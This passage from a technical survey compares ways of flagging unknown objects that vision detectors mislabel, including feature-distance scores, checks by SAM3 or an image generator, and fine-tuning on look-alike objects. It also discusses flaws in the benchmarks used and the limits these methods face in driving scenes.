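| Backbone stage 3 | 66.9 | 88.4 | 92.3 |
| Backbone stage 4 | 63.5 | 89.7 | 94.9 |
| Backbone stage 5 (last) | 74.2 | 93.0 | 96.3 |
| Feature pyramid | 53.9 | 82.3 | – |
| Second stage, hidden layer 1 | 54.7 | 60.2 | 88.2 |
| Second stage, hidden layer 2 | 58.5 | 65.0 | 86.6 |
| Logits | 78.0 | 76.9 | 84.1 |

With ranking, the AUROC rises up to the last backbone stage and then drops. The later layers serve only to find and classify objects from the trained classes. To tell a horse from the other 19 classes, the detector doesn't need to encode that a giraffe it has labelled "horse" has a two-metre neck. Training doesn't penalise the later layers for discarding that information, and a distance computed from their features can't recover it.

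The later layers may retain some of the information even if the distance doesn't reflect it. If the features of known objects follow a Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, their squared Mahalanobis distance averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 45. Being five standard deviations out in a single direction adds only 25 to an unknown object's squared distance, which is less than the ordinary variation among known objects. A classifier trained to use that direction would easily detect the object, but training it requires examples of unknown objects.

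The late layers are also sensitive to the box's exact position. When Lee and colleagues randomly shifted the boxes, to an average IoU of 0.64 with the originals, PLUM lost at most 0.6 points of AUROC, while the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, which uses the second hidden layer, lost 8 to 16 points.

The drop is even steeper in Deformable DETR. With PASCAL-VOC training, the ranked distance scores 92.9 on the backbone features and 48.8 on the decoder's output, which is no better than chance. With BDD100K training, it scores 94.4 and 87.6. *Query2Uncertainty* uses normalising flows to measure familiarity, but it also works on decoder vectors, so its densities may be a poor guide to unknown objects.

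Both of PLUM's changes are necessary. On PASCAL-VOC, measuring distance at the last backbone stage instead of the second hidden layer adds 15.7 points of AUROC, ranking within groups adds 6.5, and doing both adds 34.5. VOS, by contrast, worked best with outliers in the last hidden layer, but it retrains the detector, which can change what information that layer retains.

### Known objects among the unknowns

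Du and colleagues checked the benchmark's "unknown" photographs by hand for objects of trained classes. Wu and colleagues, who also fine-tuned detectors to ignore unknown objects, rechecked the OpenImages part with a detector that recognises more than 500 classes. They found at least one object of a trained class, such as a car, in 104 of the 1,852 images. Those 104 images held 220 such objects, equal to 12.75% of the PASCAL-VOC model's detections in the set and 13.77% of the BDD100K model's.

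The benchmark counts accepting such an object as an error, so removing the faulty images lowered the FPR95 by 9.85 points for PASCAL-VOC and 5.58 points for BDD100K.

The distortion is largest for good scores. Let $q$ be the share of "unknown" boxes that are really known, and $x$ the share of truly unknown boxes that the score accepts. If the score accepts 95% of the mislabelled boxes, as it does for other known boxes, the benchmark reports

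$$\text{FPR95}=0.95\,q+(1-q)\,x ,$$

which is too high by $q(0.95-x)$. With $q=0.1275$, a score that really accepts 20% of unknown objects appears to accept 30%, while one that accepts 90% is off by less than a point.

The formula also implies that with $q=0.1377$, even a score that rejected every unknown object would have an FPR95 of 13%. PLUM and SAFE are already close to this for BDD100K with OpenImages, at 13.9% and 14.0%, so the benchmark may have little room left to show an improvement in FPR95 on this pair of datasets. The comparison is rough because the value of $q$ comes from a different detector.

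Wu and colleagues estimate that 8.7% of PASCAL-VOC test images and 16.5% of BDD100K test images contain unknown objects, such as penguins and camels. The benchmark counts a false alarm when a score correctly flags one of them. They also estimate that unknown objects make up 5.6% of the objects in the PASCAL-VOC set. If the detector drew a box around every object, a perfect score would use up the 5% false-alarm allowance on unknown objects alone, and the threshold would have to accept some of them as known.

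They also blame unusual examples of known classes, such as birds with rare shapes or colours, which can look less familiar than real unknown objects. Leaving these out lowered the FPR95 of nearest neighbours on YOLO from 54% to 45%. This result is less convincing as a criticism of the benchmark, because they identified the unusual examples by a distance between features, so a score based on such a distance was bound to improve. A fair test should also include unusual examples of known classes, such as a pedestrian in an odd costume.

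### Recognising the photograph instead of the object

Even with correct labels, the known and unknown objects would come from different photo collections. Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi (2023), in *Incremental Object-Based Novelty Detection with Feedback Loop*, argue that methods can tell them apart by differences in style or image quality. When they took both kinds of object from a single source that was different from the training set, existing methods performed much worse.

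Lee and colleagues tested for this directly. For each detection, they computed the familiarity of a box of the same size, placed at random in the same image where it overlapped no detection. These boxes contain no detected object, so a score that depends only on objects should have an AUROC of 50. PLUM's AUROC was within 6 points of 50 in three of the four pairings, but it reached 73.5 for PASCAL-VOC with OpenImages, so its AUROC of 94.5 on detections in that pairing probably partly reflects the photographs. SAFE's AUROC on the random boxes was 21 to 44 points away from 50.

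They also replaced the known objects from PASCAL-VOC with objects of the same classes in COCO photographs, so that known and unknown objects came from the same collection. SAFE's AUROC dropped by 28.4 points, which would leave it at about chance if it started from its benchmark value of 78.6. This is possibly because SAFE learns from tiny changes to pixel values and so may respond to sharpness or compression. PLUM's AUROC changed by only 0.6 points, which also suggests that a moderate change in photographic style doesn't disrupt its ranking of known and unknown objects.

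VOS's result changed by only 0.1 points in the check by Lee and colleagues, although Caldarella and colleagues had found that its advantage largely disappeared when known and unknown objects both came from COCO. Lee and colleagues' check may be easier because the only known objects it includes are those the detector had labelled correctly.

A box's position also indicates which dataset it came from. With Deformable DETR, 2.7% of the known boxes in BDD100K touch the image border, compared with about a third of the unknown ones, because COCO and OpenImages are not driving scenes. Border contact alone separates the two at an AUROC of about 65. PLUM compares border boxes only with each other, so it can't use this difference. Its AUROC on this detector is 94.4, whereas a single threshold would give 95.8. The lower figure probably better predicts performance on a real road.

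For a system already in use, Caldarella and colleagues propose collecting examples of unknown objects where it is deployed. People confirm or reject the system's decisions about individual boxes, and a small network on top of the frozen detector learns from their answers in repeated rounds. This cut the false positive rate by about 64%. People must keep checking decisions, but they don't have to draw boxes or name the objects.

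### Unknown objects that get no box

A familiarity score applies only to boxes that the detector outputs. Montoya and colleagues found that a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K detected nothing in 59% of the benchmark's OpenImages photographs. AUROC and FPR95 exclude these images, so the published results for that set cover only about two fifths of it.

They removed the photographs that contained trained classes by hand and sorted the rest by similarity to the training data. For PASCAL-VOC, the "near" set contains animals and objects such as foxes, zebras, laptops and beds, and the "far" set contains less similar things. The photographs for BDD100K form a "farther" set. They then used the labels of the unknown objects to count how many each method found and flagged, mistook for a trained class, or missed.

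Averaged over Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR (a real-time relative of DETR), the methods correctly flagged about 14% of the near objects. In the farther set, methods using features flagged about 9% and those using logits about 3%. The detectors ignored most of the rest. Near objects were easier to find but also more likely to be mistaken for a trained class. AUROC and FPR95 barely reflected this difference. These tests predate PLUM, but PLUM leaves the detections unchanged, so it can't find the ignored objects either.

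These figures support the earlier explanation that Huseljic and colleagues and Wu and colleagues reported conflicting findings because detectors ignore most unknown objects and mislabel a minority of them.

Whether an ignored object is a problem depends on what the system is for. Ignoring the mannequin is correct if the car should brake only for people. But if the car should avoid anything solid, an ignored camel is as dangerous as a mislabelled one. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) points out that adding a score to existing boxes doesn't recover an ignored object. Montoya and colleagues suggest lowering the operating threshold, which gives more boxes a familiarity score and could reveal more unknown objects. It would also let through more false detections on ordinary background, which the score would have to reject too.

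## Checking detections with a second model

A model trained on millions of named things is more likely than the detector to keep the features that distinguish a giraffe from a horse, so it can check the detector's labels. Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt did this in September 2026 with SAM3, a model that finds whatever a short phrase describes. At the threshold that keeps 95% of known objects, their method, *SAM3-O2D2*, accepted 5% to 17% of unknown objects as known. PLUM, the best score that uses no outside model, accepted 19% to 43% with the same type of detector. But the check takes about a tenth of a second per image on a data-centre graphics processor, which is too slow for every frame of a video, and the published tests include no fog.

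### Prompting SAM3 with the predicted class

SAM3 takes an image and a phrase such as "yellow school bus" and returns an outline and a score for every matching object. According to *SAM 3* (2025), the model's training data cover 4 million distinct phrases and include hard negatives, which are phrases for things that could plausibly be in an image but aren't.

For each image, SAM3-O2D2 prompts SAM3 only with the classes that the detector has predicted there. A detection with box $b$ counts as known if SAM3, prompted with the same class, returns at least one box $b'$ that satisfies

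$$\text{IoU}(b,b')\ge0.2\quad\text{and}\quad\text{score}(b')\ge\theta .$$

Every other detection counts as unknown. Görnhardt and colleagues keep the overlap limit fixed and vary $\theta$ to compute AUROC and FPR95. The rule does not use the detector's own confidence.

In the main example, the detector correctly reports a car but labels an elephant as a cow. When prompted with "car", SAM3 returns a box in the same place as the detector's, so the car counts as known. When prompted with "cow", it returns no box around the elephant, so the check marks that detection as unknown. Nobody has to list elephants in advance, because the check only tests whether the predicted label fits.

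The low overlap limit allows for badly placed boxes, but it can also let an unknown object pass. Suppose the mannequin stands near the pedestrian, and their boxes are equally tall, 100 pixels wide and offset only horizontally, by 60 pixels. Their IoU is 40/160, or 0.25. If the detector labels both "person", SAM3's box around the pedestrian also confirms the mannequin detection.

The standard benchmark hardly tests this, because its known and unknown objects come from separate photographs. The best overlap limit there is zero, which means a matching object anywhere in the image is enough to confirm a detection. Görnhardt and colleagues therefore also used COCO photographs in which both kinds of object can appear together. On these, a limit of 0.2 gave an AUROC of 94.1 and an FPR95 of 16%, compared with 97.5 and 7% on the benchmark's COCO photographs. Lowering the limit to zero raised the FPR95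 on the mixed photographs to 21%.

SAM3's design may explain part of the drop. *CoCo-SAM3* (2026) explains that, for each prompt, SAM3 outputs a score for whether the concept is present anywhere in the image. If this score affects the box scores, it can rule out every "cow" box in a photograph without cows. In a street with a real pedestrian, the presence score for "person" is high, so it does not help reject a "person" box around the mannequin.

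### Repainting the object, or comparing it with its name

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting* (Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator as the second model. Its method, RONIN, erases the central 90% of each box's height and width, and Stable Diffusion 2 fills the gap with an object of the predicted class. If the label is right, the new object should resemble the original. In one photograph, the detector had labelled two deer "sheep", so the generator replaced them with sheep.

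RONIN then compares the original object $o$, the generated object $g$ and the label $y$. For comparisons with the label it uses CLIP, a model that turns images and phrases into vectors and places a picture close to its description. A separate image network compares the two objects. The familiarity score is

$$S=\frac{\text{sim}(o,y)^2\;\text{sim}(o,g)}{\text{sim}(g,y)} .$$

Dividing by $\text{sim}(g,y)$ corrects for labels that CLIP matches strongly or weakly with any picture. Suppose the generated sheep has a similarity of 0.6 to the label. A real sheep with a similarity of 0.6 to the label and 0.8 to the generated sheep then scores 0.48. If the deer has a similarity of 0.5 to the label and 0.6 to the generated sheep, it scores 0.25.

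Comparing the original object with its label provides most of the information. With PASCAL-VOC as the training set and COCO as the source of unknown objects, leaving out that comparison raised the FPR95 from 25% to 65%, while leaving out the comparison between the original and generated objects raised it only to 31%.

*UNI-OOD* (Li, Motamedi and colleagues, 2026) uses two identical pairs of CLIP encoders instead of a generator, one for the object and one for its background. It includes the background because the surroundings can either support a label or mislead. Small additional modules combine the results and need training on a few examples of known objects, whereas RONIN and SAM3-O2D2 need no training. An earlier method of this kind, *RUNA* (2025), combined features of the whole image with those of the object's region.

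### Accuracy

The table gives AUROC with FPR95 in brackets. The first row applies the energy score to CLIP's output for each cropped box.

| Method | VOC, COCO unknowns | VOC, OpenImages unknowns | BDD100K, COCO unknowns | BDD100K, OpenImages unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with energy | 90.3 (29.5) | 91.2 (24.6) | 74.5 (71.8) | 73.1 (53.3) |
| RONIN | 92.3 (25.4) | 93.1 (18.9) | 92.9 (26.0) | 91.9 (23.3) |
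| RUNA | 92.5 (30.7) | 93.6 (26.1) | 93.9 (16.9) | 96.8 (10.0) |
| UNI-OOD | 95.1 (22.2) | 96.3 (14.3) | 95.9 (11.3) | 98.5 (3.7) |
| SAM3-O2D2 | 97.5 (6.6) | 94.6 (16.5) | 98.5 (4.6) | 98.4 (5.0) |

SAM3-O2D2 is clearly ahead on COCO, and UNI-OOD is slightly ahead on OpenImages. Görnhardt and colleagues attribute part of their weaker OpenImages result to labelling errors in the benchmark, such as a bottle that SAM3 correctly confirmed in a photograph that was supposed to contain only unknown objects. The figures for RUNA and UNI-OOD come from their own papers, so the test conditions may differ.

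The tests of RONIN and SAM3-O2D2 used Deformable DETR and only 200 to 400 photographs from each dataset. For BDD100K with OpenImages, SAM3-O2D2's published percentages imply about 140 unknown boxes, so an FPR95 of 5% corresponds to about seven boxes. On the full BDD100K test sets, SAM3-O2D2's FPR95 stayed low, at 5% on COCO and 3% on OpenImages, while RONIN's rose to 58% and 44%. A likely reason is that BDD100K contains many small objects, which give RONIN's generator little visual information. In a separate comparison on small objects in PASCAL-VOC and COCO, RONIN's AUROC was 51, about the same as guessing, while SAM3-O2D2's was 91.

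SAM3-O2D2 is also less sensitive than RONIN to badly placed boxes. When Görnhardt and colleagues randomly shifted box edges by up to a quarter of the box's width or height, SAM3-O2D2's results stayed the same, while RONIN's FPR95 rose from 28% to 35%.

None of these results involves YOLO or Faster R-CNN. But RONIN and SAM3-O2D2 need only the image, the boxes and the labels, so they should work with any detector, even one that runs as a closed cloud service and whose training data are unavailable. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2025) describe this situation as increasingly common.

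### Whether the check can keep up with YOLO

SAM3-O2D2 can't check every frame from a YOLO detector running on live video. At 30 frames per second, only 33 milliseconds are available for each frame, and SAM3's image encoder alone takes 63 milliseconds on an A100. The rest of the model adds 36 milliseconds for one predicted class and 53 for three, so an image with three classes takes 116 milliseconds in addition to the detector's own time.

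The average of 0.1 seconds may also be too low for a city street, where cars, people and signs are nearly always in view. In 37% to 76% of the benchmark's unknown photographs, depending on the dataset, the detector predicted nothing, so SAM3 didn't have to run. In most of the others, it predicted a single class.

Görnhardt and colleagues suggest capping prompts at three per image and reserving them for the classes with the lowest average confidence. All other detections would count as known. The cap lowered accuracy on the benchmark only slightly, but it leaves the most confident labels unchecked, which is questionable when the problem is overconfidence.

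A car could instead run the check on every fourth frame, or only on detections that would make it brake. At 50 km/h, it travels 1.6 metres in 116 milliseconds. RONIN is slower, taking 0.48 seconds per image on the same hardware in its fastest tested setting. Nguyen and colleagues point out that some uses, such as sorting photographs from wildlife cameras, don't need an immediate answer.

SAM3-O2D2 needs 4.3 trillion operations for one class and 4.9 trillion for three, compared with 32 and 97 trillion for RONIN. Görnhardt and colleagues don't report memory use, but their graphics processor had 40 gigabytes of memory. Nguyen and colleagues ran RONIN on one with 11 gigabytes. With either method, the second model has to fit in memory alongside the detector.

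### When both models make the same mistake

A second model helps only if it is often right where the detector is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a generator should meet this condition because it learns what each class looks like, whereas a detector only learns to tell the trained classes apart. SAM3 is also trained to find objects, so this argument doesn't apply to it, and its advantage is instead the breadth of its training.

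Other text-prompted detectors have the same weakness as ordinary ones. Su, Huang and Chen (2026) found that text-prompted detectors assign prompted labels with high confidence to objects outside the prompted classes. SAM3's hard negatives probably reduce this problem but are unlikely to remove it.

The FPR95 is measured only on unknown objects that the detector has mislabelled, so it already reflects any overlap between the two models' mistakes on the benchmark. The overlap may be larger elsewhere. Suppose a detector mislabels 10% of unknown objects by day and 30% at night, and the second model would confirm the wrong label for 5% of unknown objects by day and 30% at night. If half the objects appear at night, the average rates are 20% and 17.5%. Multiplying these suggests that both models get 3.5% of unknown objects wrong. The true figure is 4.75%, because both models do worse at night.

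There is some evidence of such a shared weakness. SAM3-O2D2's FPR95 rose from 6% on well-lit objects to 11% on dark ones, and from 4% on large objects to 22% on small ones. The lighting test is mild because it classed objects by the brightness inside their boxes, so a black dog in sunshine could count as dark. RONIN also fails on small, partly hidden and poorly lit objects. *OODBench* (2026) found that vision-language models do worse on unusual images even when the objects belong to common categories. Zhang (2026) notes in *ODOV Benchmark the Open Domain Open Vocabulary Object Detection* that most research on open-ended detection has used clear photographs. There is therefore little basis for assuming that SAM3 would detect a pedestrian in fog that a detector nearly misses.

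Ultralytics lists 5.2 million human-annotated images and 15 external datasets among SAM3's training data. If these include the benchmark's test images, SAM3 may have learned the names of the "unknown" objects from them, which would inflate the results. Models trained on the same data can also share errors. If the annotators for both models labelled mannequins as people, both models will make the same mistake.

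Both models can mistake a look-alike for the real object, even if they share no data. In one photograph, the detector labelled a pineapple "potted plant", and SAM3 also found a potted plant there. A mannequin labelled "person" could pass the check in the same way.

More specific prompts may help. Nguyen and colleagues collected 411 examples of similar animals and objects, such as horses and zebras or dogs and foxes, then prompted the generator with descriptions such as a horse that did not look like a zebra or a donkey. This lowered RONIN's FPR95 from 7.8% to 5.7%. Both figures are far better than RONIN's results on the standard benchmark, so the hand-picked examples were probably easier in other respects.

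*NegAS* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) applies a similar idea to text-prompted detectors. It uses a language model to generate names of objects that look like the trained classes but are different kinds of object, then computes the familiarity score from both these names and the class names. A SAM3 check could likewise add the prompt "mannequin" and reject a "person" detection if "mannequin" scored higher. But this would protect only against the listed look-alikes, whereas the original check needs no list.

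### Acting on a mismatch

A mismatch doesn't prove that the object is unknown. The detector may have given a known object the wrong class or drawn a box around nothing, or SAM 3 may have missed a real object. According to the code page for Meta's *SAM 3*, the model reaches 75% to 80% of human performance on a benchmark with 270,000 concepts. The two models can also define a class differently. SAM 3 failed to confirm one correctly detected chair, apparently because it looked more like an armchair.

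Such misses were rare on PASCAL-VOC. At the threshold that rejected 5% of the detections in its photographs, 4.73% of all detections were mistakes by the detector and 0.27% were real objects that SAM3 had failed to confirm. Out of 1,000 detections, that is about 47 mistakes and three real objects. If another 20 boxes contained unknown objects, the check would flag about 19 of them, so three of the 69 flagged boxes, or 4%, would be correct detections. If fog then made SAM3 miss a tenth of the roughly 950 real objects and the other numbers stayed the same, 95 of the 161 flagged boxes, or 59%, would be correct.

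Deleting every flagged box would therefore be unsafe in a car. Even in clear weather, the flagged boxes include only 22 wrong or unknown detections for each correct one, so deletion is worthwhile only if missing a real object is less than 22 times as harmful as reacting to a false one. Some of the wrong detections are also real objects with the wrong label, such as a cyclist labelled as a pedestrian, and the car must still avoid them.

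A safer response is to keep the box but not rely on its label. The car can treat the region as an unidentified obstacle, slow down, and look for confirmation from radar or the next few frames. RONIN wrongly rejected 8.4% of the known objects in its PASCAL-VOC test, so its warnings should also be treated with caution. For wildlife photographs, the system can send each mismatch to a person, who may find that the unconfirmed "cow" is an animal the detector was never trained to recognise.

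## Fine-tuning a detector to treat look-alikes as background

Familiarity scores and second models catch false detections after the detector has made them. Wu and colleagues tried to prevent them by fine-tuning detectors on photographs of objects that resemble the trained classes, counting every detection in those photographs as a mistake. On a test set of unknown objects, fine-tuning reduced the false detections of a YOLOv10 detector trained on BDD100K from 701 to 133, while its mean average precision fell by about one point. Unlike recalibration or a check by a second model, this method changes the detector's weights, but it adds no computation when the detector runs. The gain is less certain to carry over to a mannequin in a street, because the unknown objects in both fine-tuning and testing came from ordinary photographs rather than driving scenes.

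### Choosing the look-alikes

*Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the first version of the method only to YOLOv10. This version takes its look-alikes from Caltech-256, a collection of photographs that mostly show a single object. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1, a language model, to suggest categories that look like a trained class, or are related to one, without belonging to it, and then checked the suggestions by hand. One category can serve as a look-alike for several classes. The team's model page, *M-Hood* (HugoHE), gives the example of deer for a detector trained on horses and cows.

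This produced about 2,000 images. He and colleagues ran a separate detector over them and removed any image in which it found an object of a trained class. Without this step, a detector fine-tuned on a photograph of a deer with its keeper would learn to treat the keeper as background.

*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* used an image generator to paint other objects over 9,952 cars, but in 1,307 cases the generator produced another car. Labelling those cars as unknown objects lowered the detector's average precision on cars from 54.7 to 51.0.

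### An extra term in the loss

Fine-tuning runs for 20 epochs on the original training images and the look-alikes together. The classification loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}^{\text{ft}}=\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}^{\text{train}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}^{\text{look-alike}},$$

where both terms use the detector's ordinary loss and $\lambda$ sets how much the look-alikes count. The look-alike images have no labelled boxes, so the correct score for every class is zero everywhere in them. The training images have to stay in the mix because a detector that never reported anything would be perfect on the look-alikes. CEDA used noise images in a similar way for classifiers.

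In a sigmoid detector, a score of $p$ in a look-alike image adds a loss of $-\log(1-p)$. A deer that scores 0.8 as a horse adds 1.61, and one that scores 0.1 adds 0.11. The derivative of this loss with respect to the logit is $p$, so the most confident mistakes produce the largest gradients.

Fine-tuning lowers YOLOv10's class scores, which He and colleagues describe as suppressing objectness, although the model has no separate objectness score. They trained it with its standard settings on a single V100, an older data-centre graphics processor. False detections dropped sharply in the first epoch and soon levelled off at about a fifth of the original number. Average precision fell at first but had recovered most of the loss by the twentieth epoch.

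Faster R-CNN already has a "background" class that can be used to label the look-alikes. Training on them fills a gap in Girshick's original recipe, which never trained the second stage on well-framed boxes around unlabelled objects. Wu and colleagues froze the backbone, so fine-tuning on the look-alikes changed only the later layers. A familiarity score such as PLUM, which is computed from backbone features, should therefore still work with its old reference data.

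They also used Faster R-CNN's background score at inference. The usual post-processing is based only on the scores of the trained classes. If a proposal scores 0.30 for "person" and 0.60 for "background", a threshold of 0.25 keeps it as a person, even though its background score is twice as high. Including the background score makes it possible to drop that box.

RT-DETR matches its queries to labelled objects one to one, as DETR does. A look-alike image, such as one of a deer, has no labelled objects to match, so the loss pushes down the class scores of every query, including one with a perfect box around the deer.

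### Results for the three detectors

He and colleagues built two test sets from OpenImages, each with about 1,000 photographs, and checked that neither contained objects from the classes the detector was trained on. The near-OOD set shows objects similar to those in the trained classes. The far-OOD set shows less similar objects and scenes with no recognisable object. They count any detection that scores above 0.25 in these images as false.

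The table gives the counts on near-OOD images. The filter uses the nearest-neighbour score, with its threshold set to keep 95% of detections on familiar images. The BDD100K rows come from Wu and colleagues, and the PASCAL-VOC row comes from the earlier version.

| Detector and training set | Original | Original with filter | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, BDD100K | 701 | 363 | 133 | 80 |
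| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 2,576 | – | 394 | 207 |
| RT-DETR, BDD100K | 3,145 | – | 967 | 525 |
| YOLOv10, PASCAL-VOC | 991 | 424 | 364 | 195 |

On BDD100K, fine-tuning removed 81% of YOLOv10's false detections, 85% of Faster R-CNN's and 69% of RT-DETR's. The filter alone removed 48% of YOLOv10's. Fine-tuning's advantage nearly disappears on PASCAL-VOC, where it removed 63% and the filter removed 57%. Results on far-OOD images were similar in the earlier version, where false detections fell from 641 to 136 for the BDD100K model and from 431 to 140 for the PASCAL-VOC model.

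The original counts are a poor basis for judging which detector is safest, because a score of 0.25 means something different for each detector. Their ranking might change at a threshold of 0.4.

Adding the filter to a fine-tuned detector is worthwhile because the false detections that remain after fine-tuning are hard to recognise by their confidence scores. When He and colleagues ranked the remaining boxes by largest logit, a measure of confidence, 88% of the near-OOD boxes still passed at the same 95% setting on BDD100K, and 90% on PASCAL-VOC. With the nearest-neighbour score, about 60% passed on each dataset. The filter uses 4 megabytes of memory and takes 0.30 milliseconds, which is negligible beside the tenth of a second that SAM3 needs. However, the 95% setting means that it also discards one in twenty detections on familiar images.

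The filtered counts for Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR may be unreliable. Wu and colleagues report identical FPR95 values for the BDD100K filters on the two detectors. Such different designs are unlikely to match on every figure, so at least one row is probably a copying error, and neither is safe to rely on. *M-Hood* also lists 270 false detections for the fine-tuned and filtered Faster R-CNN, while the later paper lists 207, although their unfiltered counts are almost the same (395 and 394).

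### Horses that look like pedestrians

BDD100K has no class for horses, and the driving detector labelled some of them as pedestrians. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned it on a small number of horse photographs and tested it on others. With 64 images, pedestrian detections on horses fell by more than 60%. Returns diminished beyond about 200 images.

This claim is more modest than the main one, because the detector only has to handle a kind of object it was just trained on. It may also be more useful in practice. An operator whose cars keep braking for the same shop mannequins could collect a few dozen pictures of them and fine-tune the detector on those.

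The operator also wouldn't need to fine-tune on all of the original training data. Wu and colleagues kept only the 2,000 training images on which the YOLOv10 model made the most errors. Fine-tuning on these images and the usual look-alikes gave 170 near-OOD and 63 far-OOD detections, compared with 133 and 85 when they used the full training set. Average precision was 24.9, compared with 25.6 for the full set.

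### Birds in the bushes

Wu and colleagues think the original detectors rely too much on the background and on partial cues. Many of the false "birds" that the PASCAL-VOC model reported were in green scenes full of trees. In the training photographs, birds and foliage usually appear together, so a detector can learn to respond to either. A simple model of such a score is

$$p=1-(1-o)(1-c),$$

where $o$ is the evidence from the object and $c$ the evidence from its surroundings. A bird in a tree with $o=0.9$ and $c=0.7$ scores 0.97. The same tree with no bird scores 0.70. Ordinary training does little to correct this, because in most pictures with that background the bird really is there. An unlabelled squirrel in the same tree would correct it, since the foliage then comes with a target of zero.

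The evidence is saliency maps, which are heat maps of the detector's internal activity. For each detection, Wu and colleagues cropped the matching region from the feature maps and averaged it into a single image. The bright areas mostly covered the object in correct detections, but covered vegetation, edges and corners in false ones. After fine-tuning, the maps for known objects showed less activity in the background.

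This evidence is suggestive at best. The maps show where the features are strong, which isn't necessarily what the score depends on. They stop at the edge of the box, so they can't show the influence of the wider scene. The before-and-after comparison uses only known objects, because most of the false detections are gone after fine-tuning. The evidence is also limited to PASCAL-VOC, since objects in BDD100K are often too small for readable maps. A much better test would be to replace the foliage behind a false bird and check whether its score falls.

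Work on image classifiers comes closer to such a test because it changes how the network responds to background. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that images of known and unknown objects often have similar backgrounds. Its method uses features from background patches of the training images as stand-ins for unknown objects, and fine-tunes the network to respond to them less. This reduced overconfidence on real images of unknown objects.

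Fine-tuning on look-alikes doesn't remove every error. With the filter added, the PASCAL-VOC model still labelled a monkey on grass as a bird and an offshore drilling platform as a boat. Other remaining errors, such as labelling a white tiger cub as a cat and a clothed bear sculpture as a person, have little to do with the background. The sculpture is about as close to the mannequin as the published examples come.

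### Learning the object or the photograph

If resemblance were essential, fine-tuning on less similar objects should work much worse. Wu and colleagues tested this by changing how they selected the categories. Instead of using the language model's suggestions, they used CLIP to rank the candidate categories by how similar either their names or their pictures were to each trained class. Each time, they used 500 look-alike images with the 2,000 error-prone training images. The original YOLOv10 model starts from 770 near-OOD detections in this comparison, not 701.

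| Look-alike categories | Near-OOD detections | Far-OOD detections | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original detector) | 770 | 574 | 26.3 |
| Suggested by the language model | 219 | 93 | 25.1 |
| Three most similar names | 143 | 60 | 24.6 |
| Three least similar names | 226 | 108 | 25.2 |
| Three most similar pictures | 233 | 89 | 25.0 |
| Three least similar pictures | 239 | 132 | 25.3 |

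Wu and colleagues conclude that closer look-alikes suppress more false detections but reduce accuracy slightly more. This holds for names, but even the least similar categories removed about 70% of the near-OOD detections, almost as many as the language model's choices. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on choosing look-alikes carefully.

One possibility is that almost any well-framed object without a label is useful, since ordinary training offers few of them. Another is that the detector may learn to lower its scores in any picture that doesn't look like a view of the road. The driving model's known objects all appear in images from a car's camera, while its look-alikes all appear in ordinary photographs centred on one object. The test images are ordinary photographs too, so a detector could do well on them this way, and the result wouldn't show whether it can ignore a mannequin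 at the kerb. The same concern applies to familiarity scores on the standard benchmark.

The weaker PASCAL-VOC results fit this explanation, because that model's training images are everyday photographs and the shortcut would help it less. They don't prove it, because PASCAL-VOC also has many animal and furniture classes. More of the unknown objects therefore resemble the classes the model was trained on, which could also explain the weaker results. Counting false detections on unknown objects in real street images, before and after fine-tuning, would distinguish the two explanations.

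### What a count at one threshold leaves out

During fine-tuning, the average confidence of the driving model's near-OOD detections fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Since the average started at only 0.46, many of the original false detections were fairly weak, and a car that brakes only for detections above 0.5 confidence would have ignored a good share of them anyway. The counts don't show how many scored above 0.5 or 0.8.

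A fixed threshold also makes it hard to tell whether the detector has learned to separate unknown objects from known ones or has only lowered all its scores. Suppose fine-tuning only subtracted 1.5 from every logit. A score of 0.60 would fall to the threshold of 0.25, so every detection that used to score less than 0.60 would no longer be counted. The false detections had an average score of 0.46, so this would probably remove most of them. Average precision would not change, because the detections would stay in the same order. But a pedestrian whose score fog had reduced to 0.60 would now be right at the threshold, and one at 0.55 would be missed.

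The training images keep raising the scores of labelled pedestrians, so a uniform drop of this size is unlikely, but a smaller one would still make the counts look better than they should. Anyone using the method should therefore measure both average precision and how many known objects the detector misses at the operating threshold.

*A Closer Look at Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (2026) avoids this problem by adding images without any target objects to the test set and computing average precision over all the images. False detections then lower the result only if they score higher than correct ones, so lowering all scores uniformly does not improve it. The paper tested detectors fine-tuned on a handful of examples. Accuracy fell with every fine-tuning strategy when the extra images were included, so fine-tuning alone does not prevent overconfidence.

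The counts also don't measure calibration. If fine-tuning lowers the confidence of a group of pedestrian detections from 0.9 to 0.7, and nine in ten of them are still correct, the detector has gone from well calibrated to underconfident on that group. A Platt or isotonic map fitted before fine-tuning would no longer suit the new scores, so recalibration has to come after fine-tuning.

Wu and colleagues don't report results for fog or night separately. BDD100K was recorded in varied weather and lighting, so the driving model's average precision covers these conditions, but a drop limited to them might not show in the average. The nearest substitute is the result for small and partly hidden objects, whose average precision hardly changed (from 2.8 to 2.6 and from 6.6 to 6.5 with the language model's look-alikes). This is mildly reassuring about how those objects are ranked, but their confidence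 scores could still have fallen.

### Painting outliers into street scenes

An image generator can put unknown objects into the same surroundings as known ones, so that a model can't use the photograph's style to tell them apart. In *Can OOD Object Detectors Learn from Foundation Models?*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to name objects that could replace each trained class. The example in their prompt lists mannequin, sculpture, scarecrow, doll and puppet as replacements for "person". Stable Diffusion then painted the new object over the old one and left the rest of the scene alone. The team kept only replacements whose features resembled the original object's, reasoning that hard examples are the most useful for training. They used these to train a small network that flags unknown objects, without changing the detector itself.

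Generated outliers don't always help. In *Dream-Box*, Isaac-Medina and Breckon (2025) trained a Faster R-CNN with objects generated from prompts for impossible things, such as a version of the object floating in mid-air with strange edges. On PASCAL-VOC with COCO unknowns, its FPR95 was 59%, worse than the 48% for VOS and the 57% for the plain energy score, which needs no outliers.

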